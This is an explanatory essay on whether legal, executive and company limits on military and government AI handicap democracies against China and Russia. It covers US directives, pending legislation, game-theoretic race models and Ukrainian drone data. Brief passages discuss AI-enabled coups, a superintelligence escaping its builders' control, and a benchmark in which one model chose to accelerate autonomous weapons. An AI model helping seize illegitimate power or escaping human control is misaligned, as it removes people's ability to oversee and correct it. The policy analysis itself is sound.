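# Whether limits on government and military AI use handicap democracies against autocracies

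## The objection and the limits it targets

Democracies limit how their armed forces, intelligence agencies and police may use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these limits are laws, some are internal orders that a minister can rewrite, and a few come from AI companies that refuse to supply AI for certain uses. Critics object that rival autocracies, above all China and Russia, accept no such limits, so a democracy that restrains itself gives up power it may one day need to survive.

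A *limit* is any rule, contract term, oversight procedure or model behaviour that stops a government from using AI in a way it otherwise could. A *handicap* is a loss of power relative to a rival, caused by a limit. A limit can do harm without causing a handicap. If a safety review delays a logistics programme by six months, the delay hurts the army, but it is a handicap only if a rival gains on the army as a result.

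Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, because its officials publish many of their rules on military AI and have openly fought over them.

### Who makes the objection, and in what words

The bluntest official statement of the objection comes from the US Department of War, the name the Trump administration gave the Department of Defense in September 2025. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who issued the strategy, told senior leaders to settle questions of risk "as if we were at war".

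The Senate Armed Services Committee used similar language in the summary of its defence bill for fiscal 2027, which placed China and Russia in an "axis of aggressors" and warned of a century "defined by authoritarian, autocratic regimes". But the same bill would write limits on autonomous weapons into law, so its drafters evidently did not think rivalry with autocracies rules out limits.

In the strategy's unclassified text, Hegseth argued only that the side that adopts AI faster will win, so whatever slows adoption is dangerous. He did not name China or say what limits any rival observes. The full objection also depends on the rival facing a shorter delay or none, because equal delays would not change the balance between two states.

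### Four claims

The objection succeeds against a given limit only if four claims hold: the limit binds the government in practice, it removes useful capability, rivals face no comparable limit, and the loss outweighs whatever the limit protects.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit binds | Officials drop or delay a use they wanted because of the limit | Waivers, exemptions, a second supplier, or a rule that the same officials can rewrite |
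| It reduces useful capability | Forces under the limit do worse in tests or combat than similar forces without it | No difference in results, or a barred use that proves unreliable anyway |
| Rivals face nothing comparable | Rival forces field the barred use freely | Rival rules, or a ruler's fear of his own army, slow the same use |
| The loss outweighs the protection | The limit changes the outcome of crises or wars, while the abuse it guards against is rare or has other checks | The abuse is likely or hard to reverse, or the limit itself brings strength, for instance through allies |

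If one of the objection's claims is false for a particular limit, the objection fails for that limit but may still hold for others. A ban on AI in nuclear launch and a company's refusal to support domestic surveillance may well call for different conclusions.

Defenders of a limit can rebut the first claim by replying that the limit does not really bind, but this also weakens the case for having it. The easier a limit is to waive, the less it can handicap a country in a war, and the less it protects anyone in peacetime.

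The third claim covers more than written law. China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and the party's need for control could slow the army's use of AI much as a statute would. Rulers who fear their generals often use *coup-proofing* measures to stop the army from seizing power, such as splitting commands or promoting officers for loyalty. Chinese rules and statements on AI are also evidence, but the systems the PLA fields should count for more.

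The objection also applies only to *one-sided restraint*, which means keeping a limit whether or not the rival keeps a similar one. *Reciprocal restraint* means keeping a limit on condition that the rival keeps it too, and the third claim does not apply as long as the rival does. Each side then needs *verification*, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreed limit.

### Five kinds of limit

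**Statutes** are the most binding limits, because a president cannot lift them alone. For example, the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that authorises US military programmes, bans certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Officials lose access to capable, cheap models, but the ban keeps a rival's software out of American systems, so this limit probably makes the country stronger.

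**Executive directives** are orders that a government gives itself. The main American directive on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. It is meant to reduce the chance that a weapon attacks something its commander did not intend it to attack.

**Oversight by courts and legislatures** works largely by requiring the executive to explain its actions to people outside it. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews certain spying by US agencies. Congress created it in 1978, after the Senate's Church Committee exposed surveillance of Americans. Both forms of oversight are meant to prevent secret powers from expanding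 unnoticed.

Companies set limits as well. A *company refusal* is an AI developer's decision not to serve certain government uses, made through its contract terms or its model's training. Contract terms are the familiar form. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

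**Refusals trained into models** are a newer kind of limit. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. Anthropic wrote the January 2026 version for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so the constitution does not show what a model on a classified network would refuse.

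The two kinds of company refusal fail in different ways. A contract term is useful only if the company learns of a breach, but *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, notes that government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data. A trained refusal needs no monitoring, but it can block a lawful order in the middle of an operation. Forethought accepts that it is hard to define what models should refuse without making them refuse too much.

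### What the limits protect

Some limits guard against error, while others guard against the government itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most detailed argument for the second kind. It argues that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Several commanders did refuse in South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. If machines that obey one person replace the soldiers, that check disappears. A plotter would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening.

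Surveillance of millions of citizens also used to require an enormous staff, who could leak, stall or object. With AI processing the information, a government would need far fewer people and could prosecute its political enemies on a scale that no human bureaucracy has managed. Making AI more obedient does not solve this problem, because an obedient system could help someone stage a coup.

The coup argument rests on hypothetical scenarios. Nobody has yet staged such a coup, and Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks it described all depend on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. The surveillance argument depends much less on future advances, since existing models already read text and images in bulk.

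In one scenario that bears directly on the objection, tension with a rival power rises and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state wants the robots to obey his orders. Everyone is afraid of falling behind, so the developers hurry and leave out a safeguard. They train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

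### The American rules now in force

Several orders in Hegseth's January strategy target limits on AI use. The strategy gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An *"any lawful use" clause* lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", a phrase that arguably covers refusals trained into a model. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement.

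These orders rely almost entirely on the word "lawful", but there is little relevant law. Forethought notes that only a department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military.

Hegseth told the Department of War to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what the people responsible for it intend. The department gave no estimate of either risk, but it set a target of deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. By contrast, Basumallik and colleagues point to a section of the fiscal 2026 act in which Congress had required the department, when writing security requirements for AI contractors, to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risks to national security.

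On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25, President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. Most of the restrictions were in a framework issued alongside NSM-25. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* describes the framework's short list of prohibited uses, including any in the nuclear firing chain, and a longer list of "high-impact" uses that agencies could pursue under closer oversight.

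In its fact sheet on the new memorandum, the White House, in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet does not mention the old list of prohibited uses. Two of the points it does contain matter here:

- Agencies must ensure that no outside entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. On its face this stops a developer from adding a refusal through an update. It is less clear what it means for a refusal already in the model on delivery.
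- The government promises never to use AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people". The promise goes exactly as far as existing law. It would not obviously prevent agencies from buying personal data from brokers and running AI over it, a gap that Forethought wants legislators to close.

Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon with *terminal guidance* has software that steers it over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, and the directive classes such homing munitions as semi-autonomous. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

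The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designers to build them so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. A new system normally needs approval from three senior officials at each of two reviews, one before formal development and another before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both reviews, with the research chief joining them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. If the military need is urgent, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews.

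This rule makes the first of the four claims look weak. The reviews can delay a weapon but not block one that the department is determined to have, since the department itself grants the waivers and writes the directive.

Hegseth's 90-day deadline for the update ran out around 3 September 2026. No revised text appears to have become public, so the January 2023 version remains the latest known. Congress may know more, because an earlier defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

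### The AI Guardrails Act and the defence bill

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants to write part of this policy into law. According to her office, the main limits in her AI Guardrails Act are that a human must make the final decision to fire lethal autonomous weapons, the military may not use AI to spy on Americans, and a human must control the launch of nuclear weapons. Her office announced that the Senate Armed Services Committee had included the act in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, although Slotkin voted against the draft over its cost and the war in Iran.

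*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text instead largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. If that is right, the draft gives the least detail on the protection that matters most to people who fear abuse at home.

The committee went further on weapons. Its draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check performance under realistic conditions, though the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft forbids using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's Republican majority accepted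 all of these provisions into the base text, so senators of both parties treated these particular limits as compatible with rapid adoption.

The limits might not bind in a war. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the reviews aside. The looser House version gives the department a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising and ending the use of force, but leaves most of the detail to the department.

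The AI Guardrails Act had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it was unclear whether it would. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's draft (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong AI provisions (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). On 12 November, Ioanes described a continuing fight over another part of the bill (2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). Until Congress settles the text, US statutes on autonomous weapons mostly require reporting.

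### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt by democracies to regulate AI in general, but Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. The act therefore does not limit a European defence ministry's choice of targeting system, but it does limit police forces, because the exemption does not cover ordinary law enforcement.

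The Atlantic Council nevertheless applies a version of the objection to such civil rules. Most military AI now grows out of commercial technology, so an exemption does not fully shield military AI from civil rules. Those rules may shape which products companies build, and judges may read them in ways that affect what armed forces can do. Compliance may also add cost or risk for firms that sell to both civil and military buyers. For these reasons the Atlantic Council expects reliance on exemptions to be "ineffective at best".

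The word "exclusively" in the act gives this argument some support, since a system that also has civilian uses can be subject to the rules. But the Atlantic Council presents these as potential effects to watch for. They would become evidence for the first two claims only with a case in which a European force wanted a capability and could not get it.

### A concession from the other side

Some people who want more limits accept part of the objection. Forethought argues that legislatures should set binding rules for AI in the military, surveillance and law enforcement before automation removes the officials who might have refused an unlawful order. Its proposals include logging all government use of AI, training government systems to follow the law as well as instructions, and capping the autonomous force any one person can command.

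In a footnote to those proposals, the author grants that some of the rules may slow adoption and takes this downside seriously: "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." The author therefore prefers safeguards that do not significantly reduce capability.

This accepts the fourth claim's standard, that a limit must be worth the power it gives up, but not that existing limits give up much power or that rivals are free of them. The standard also helps sort proposals. Forethought suggests geofencing as one way to keep autonomous weapons from being turned on domestic opponents, and software that disables armed drones over a country's own cities does little to weaken a force fighting abroad. Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorise a use of autonomous force, which is a harder case because the same rule could slow the response to a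 foreign attack.

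## When one-sided restraint loses in models of competition

Whether a limit is worth the power a country loses by adopting it depends partly on what the rival does. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this, whose results depend on what others choose. A model can show what would have to be true for one-sided restraint to be a mistake, but it can't measure how much power a country would lose under a real limit.

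### The dilemma behind the objection

The objection usually assumes a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, although both would be better off if they had both stayed silent.

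Suppose two rival states each decide whether to keep a limit on military AI. A state scores 3 if both keep the limit and 2 if neither does. If only one keeps it, that state scores 0 and its rival 4. A state that expects restraint from its rival can get 4 instead of 3 by dropping its limit, and a state that expects no restraint can get 2 instead of 0. Both therefore drop the limit and score 2 each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this outcome a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

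*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the objection in much the same way. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Work on safety slows the growth of capability, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the lowest workable level. This result follows from the definition of security, which leaves out any damage a state's AI does to the state itself. Under that definition, one-sided restraint could never make a state more secure, however dangerous the technology.

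### Adding the harm a state does to itself

We can now subtract an amount *h* from the score of any state that drops its limit, to represent the harm the state does to itself through accidents, abuse of its own citizens or the loss of allies. Some of that harm may be military. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the United States may fall behind China by lowering its safety thresholds to adopt AI faster, because adversaries can exploit the weaknesses of the models it adopts.

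| Score to a state | Rival keeps the limit | Rival drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the limit | 3 | 0 |
| State drops the limit | 4 − *h* | 2 − *h* |

The best choice depends on the size of *h*:

- If *h* is below 1, dropping the limit still pays whatever the rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma stands.
- If *h* is between 1 and 2, each state prefers to do what the other does. Against a restrained rival, 3 beats 4 − *h*, but against an unrestrained one, 2 − *h* beats 0. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.
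- If *h* is above 2, keeping the limit is best even when the rival drops it.

In a stag hunt, a state has to judge the probability *p* that the rival will keep the limit. Keeping the limit scores 3*p* on average. Dropping it scores *p*(4 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *h*), which simplifies to 2*p* + 2 − *h*. Keeping the limit is therefore better when *p* exceeds 2 − *h*.

In full, this threshold is (2 − *h*)/(2 − 1). The numerator is what a state loses by restraining itself when its rival does not. The denominator is that loss plus the *h* − 1 that the state gains by restraining itself when its rival does too, and with these scores it always equals 1. If *h* is 1.5, *p* must exceed 0.5, so the state must be more than 50% sure that its rival will restrain itself. That threshold rises to 90% if *h* is 1.1 and falls to 10% if *h* is 1.9.

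A limit can handicap a state and still be worth keeping. Suppose *h* is 2.5 and only the rival drops the limit. The restrained state scores 0 and the rival 1.5, but the restrained state would score −0.5 if it dropped the limit too. Here the limit binds, it reduces useful capability, and the rival has no comparable limit, but the objection fails on its fourth claim because the loss does not outweigh the protection.

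Whether one-sided restraint loses in these models depends largely on who chooses the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma between two defence ministers, but treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. An autonomous weapon that often hits the wrong target could fit either game. In the benchmark's weapons example, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit.

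### What the example leaves out

The example has one limit and one *h*, but governments keep many limits at once. A rule against mass surveillance at home may barely reduce a state's power against a foreign rival. Before harm is counted, the state then scores about the same with or without the limit, so even a small *h* makes restraint the better choice. A rule that slows the fielding of a useful drone could give the opposite result. Measuring the real size of these effects requires tests and combat data.

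The example also assumes that the states choose only once. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to drop its limit for good as soon as the other does. Mutual restraint then holds even with *h* at zero, as long as the chance of another round is at least one half, because a state that cheats gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. This result supports only reciprocal restraint, and it requires each side to notice when the other cheats.

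Repeating the game does not always lead to cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both sides will cheat in that round, so they have no reason to hold back in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that each does best by sabotaging the other. In that model, repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, and only a build-up of catastrophic risks that threaten both countries could create conditions for cooperation.

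States are also unsure what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this uncertainty among competing AI firms by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A government that underestimates *p* may drop a limit that both sides wanted to keep. Sarah Kreps thinks this kind of uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable because it would shorten the period of guessing. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Their essays appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

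When these models are applied to democracies and autocracies, their biggest omission is probably that a ruler may not share the harm from dropping a limit. Suppose dropping it does 2.5 units of harm to a country, but 2 of those units fall on the ruler's domestic opponents and the ruler does not mind. The country as a whole would do best to keep the limit even if its rival did not, but the ruler counts only 0.5 units of harm and drops the limit whatever the rival does. A ruler who gains from weakening those opponents has even more reason to drop it.

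A democracy that faces such a ruler should put *p* at zero, unless the technology also threatens the ruler's own hold on power. With *p* at zero, it does better to drop its own limit whenever *h* is below 2. The objection is strongest here, and it holds even if only the autocrat is in a prisoner's dilemma. A democracy that would have restrained itself if its rival had too still loses by restraining itself alone.

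Elected leaders can be tempted in the same way. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that an American ruling party is also playing its own game to stay in power, and that its short-term choices may go against the country's long-term interest. A president who suffers none of the harm from domestic surveillance may see a prisoner's dilemma where the country as a whole would do better to keep the limit. This is a reason for legislatures and courts, rather than the officials who would use the power, to set such limits.

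### When leaders and laggards cut corners

Most formal work on AI rivalry is about the race to develop a technology first, often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the tasks people can. These race models fit limits that slow the development or fielding of a weapon better than limits on what a government does with a finished system at home, because a rule such as a ban on spying on citizens does not decide who builds the best AI.

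In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams that each have a fixed capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus their *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1.

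If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader always wins. It sets its safety level at the size of its lead divided by the enmity, or at 1, which means no risk of disaster, if the lead is larger than the enmity. At that level, the second team could overtake only by running so much risk that it would gain nothing. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity would double its safety level to 0.4.

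If teams know only their own capability, the weakest take the greatest risks. In the model, disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, since even at the highest level of enmity a team finds the two outcomes equally bad.

The laggard plays a larger role in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version raises a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

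A laggard that is far behind waits, because cutting corners on safety would hardly improve its chances, but one that is close enough to win and hostile enough to dread losing takes the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A tie can be safer than a small gap, because a laggard that has caught up can get the same performance at less risk. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found the closest races the most dangerous, so advice to keep or avoid a narrow lead depends heavily on the model.

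Stafford and colleagues also consider harm that, like *h*, falls mainly on the state that fields the technology. The leader then has no reason to hurry to prevent the rival's accident, but the desire to win can still lead both states to take risks.

Safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always field their most powerful versions if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither state fields them while one is ahead. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the total danger, because both states would start using versions they had avoided.

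*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race for a powerful and dangerous new military technology. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large chance of victory. In these highly decisive races, states that learn they are close in capability cut safety sharply to try to win. In other races, according to Emery-Xu's summary of the work, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy.

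*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two evenly matched countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Winning is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the dilemma holds for any *c* below 2.

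Care is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large *c* becomes, because the careful country suffers *c* anyway. Restraint lets a state avoid *h* but not *c*, so the kind of harm a limit prevents matters as much as the amount. Abuse of citizens hurts the country whose government commits it, so that country can prevent it alone. An accidental war hurts both sides, and one side's restraint removes only part of the risk.

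Roussel and colleagues find a case for one-sided restraint even when both states would suffer the disaster, but only if the disaster is extremely bad. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state may still win, in which case there is no catastrophe.

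For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the model's predictions depend on the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the value of winning safely. Both states race if the ratio is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do. A state benefits from pausing alone only if the ratio is above about 8.9.

A state that is well ahead may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, its best choice is to pause even though its rival will race, and its chance of winning then falls to 62%. The leader accepts this handicap because it fears a catastrophe more than coming second.

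Nobody has measured how much harm such a catastrophe would do, so we cannot tell from the model which case applies. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly expect the harm to be great. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Would a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premises of people who want the United States to race and argue that those premises lead to the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act to survive. If both are true, a racing state faces three dangers:

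- **War.** A rival that expects to end up helpless has reason to attack the project's data centres before the work is finished. If the rival can steal the work instead, the leader loses its lead.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. It would probably gain such power only by improving very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
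- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, so a race to protect democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", their term for a stag hunt. Each state would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too, and Katzke and Futerman think that even checks that are far from perfect could provide enough confidence.

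Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0 and the state that holds back gets 2. Those last two numbers look reversed, because as printed a state would always do better by holding back, which contradicts the text. With the numbers swapped, a state should hold back if its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

In another example from the same paper, restraint requires far more trust. The United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. Since building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back, the United States builds even though it expects China to hold back. It would choose restraint only if it were more than 90% sure that China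 would hold back too.

That example leaves out war and concentrated power. If those dangers added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of building, holding back would be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the dangers are serious, but they do not estimate them, and they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They therefore show only that racing could defeat its own purpose.

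Katzke and Futerman's argument also covers only superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They add that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Someone who accepts their whole argument could still oppose limits on AI-guided drones.

The best reply is that a decisive lead makes misplaced trust far more harmful. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the underlying view the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does most AI research, even a small lead keeps growing until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its advantage to build weapons that could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

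On this view, a state that restrains itself alone may never recover. If its score for doing so in the worked example is −10 instead of 0, and *h* stays at 1.5, keeping the limit scores 13*p* − 10 on average and dropping it scores 2*p* + 0.5. The state must then be about 95% sure that its rival will also keep the limit, up from 50%, before keeping it is the better choice. Keeping the limit alone would be better than dropping it only if *h* were above 12.

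*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an opponent who points out that the losing side cannot retaliate against a cheat by suddenly building its own system. So even if mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides, it may be too dangerous to choose.

Supporters of the doctrine also have an answer to the danger of war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted rules on superintelligence. A state that was far ahead could also slow down for safety, as a leader with a large lead does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

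Both answers require a large lead, and the offer works only if China can see that lead. Until the lead is that large, a rival can still steal the work or attack the data centres, and this is the period that worries Katzke and Futerman. The doctrine also assumes that the builders can control what they build, because winning the race gives no protection if they cannot.

James Fearon, a political scientist, challenges the premise that both sides of this argument accept. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state. Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, cut its systems off from outside networks or deliver its weapons in other ways.

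If Fearon is right, being behind is not fatal, and the score for restraining alone moves back from −10 towards 0. A rival would also have less reason to attack the leader's project. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state might attack preventively because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible.

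## What tests and battlefield data show about the military cost of limits

Models of competition take the disadvantage from a limit as given, but real limits can affect an army in different ways. A limit can reduce speed by delaying decisions, accuracy by causing more attacks to miss or hit the wrong target, and scale by reducing how many weapons or targets the same staff can handle. The same limit can worsen one of these and improve another. For example, a second check on a target takes time but catches mistakes.

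### Drones under radio jamming

The best evidence that limits on military AI can be a handicap comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian pilots fly most of their small strike drones by radio, steering by live video from an onboard camera. If Russian jamming cuts the link before the drone arrives, the attack usually fails. Terminal guidance removes much of this weakness, because the drone no longer needs the link once the pilot has locked on to a target.

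Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, gathered figures on the difference in March 2025 for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Manual attacks succeeded about 10–20% of the time and guided ones about 70–80%. For 100 drones, the reported figures work out as follows:

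| | Manual control | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per 100 drones | 10–20 | 70–80 |
| Drones needed per target | 8–9 | 1–2 |
| Targets that 100 drones could deal with | 11–12 | 50–100 |

An army that gave up guidance would therefore make 50 to 70 fewer successful attacks per 100 drones launched. To match the successes of 100 guided drones, it would need 350 to 800 manual ones. CSIS describes the gain from guidance as three- to fourfold, but that fits only the top of the range of manual success rates. Compared with a 10% manual success rate, guidance would multiply successes by seven or eight.

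These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, not from trials in which similar crews attacked similar targets under the same jamming. Crews may also save guided drones for targets that suit them, and forces sometimes count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. But even if guided drones succeeded only 40% of the time, far below the reported rate, they would still succeed at least twice as often as manual ones.

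Guidance also lets an army use many more people as operators, because a soldier can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and called the potential result "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". At the midpoints of the reported success rates, putting guidance on half of the drones would roughly triple successful attacks, from about 15 to 45 per 100 drones. The rest of the increase would have to come from buying more drones.

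By July 2026, Ukraine was using semi-autonomous drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres to attack Russian supply convoys well behind the front. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, credits these drones with beginning to shift the initiative in Ukraine's favour. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026) describes Russia's work on the same technology. An army that gave up terminal guidance could not expect Russia to give it up too.

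### Which limits would forbid these drones?

Most of the limits now in dispute would not prohibit Ukraine's drones that lock on to a target. The pilot who locks on to a vehicle makes the final decision to fire, as Senator Slotkin's bill would require, and Directive 3000.09 would class the drone as semi-autonomous. Anthropic's contract terms covered only fully autonomous weapons. The drones also don't depend on a large commercial language model. Ukrainian companies train small image-recognition models, often from open-source software, and run them on cheap chips inside the drone.

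The drone data therefore show that military AI can be very valuable, but not that existing limits greatly weaken the militaries that follow them. The data would be strong evidence against a ban broad enough to include terminal guidance.

The Senate draft's rule that operators must be able to stop an autonomous weapon could have that effect by accident if Congress or the department extended it to guided drones. The rule would be hard to meet in the conditions where guidance is most useful, because a pilot whose link has failed can't call the drone back. Requiring that the pilot be able to stop the attack only until the link fails would avoid the problem.

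A ban on autonomous weapons would matter more for three uses that go further than terminal guidance:

- **Swarms.** In a true swarm, drones communicate and divide the targets among themselves. In March 2025 CSIS found only small experiments. If a person must approve every target, the number of people available limits the size of the attack.
- **Missile defence.** Incoming missiles can arrive too fast for a person to approve each interception. This is a strong case for autonomy, and the targets are missiles rather than people. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some supervised defensive systems from its senior reviews.
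- **Lost links.** If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has chosen a target, a drone that obeys the ban has to turn back, crash or carry on to a place the pilot has already set. An autonomous weapon could search for a target of its own. Drones that fly 200 kilometres are more exposed to this problem than those that lock on from one or two.

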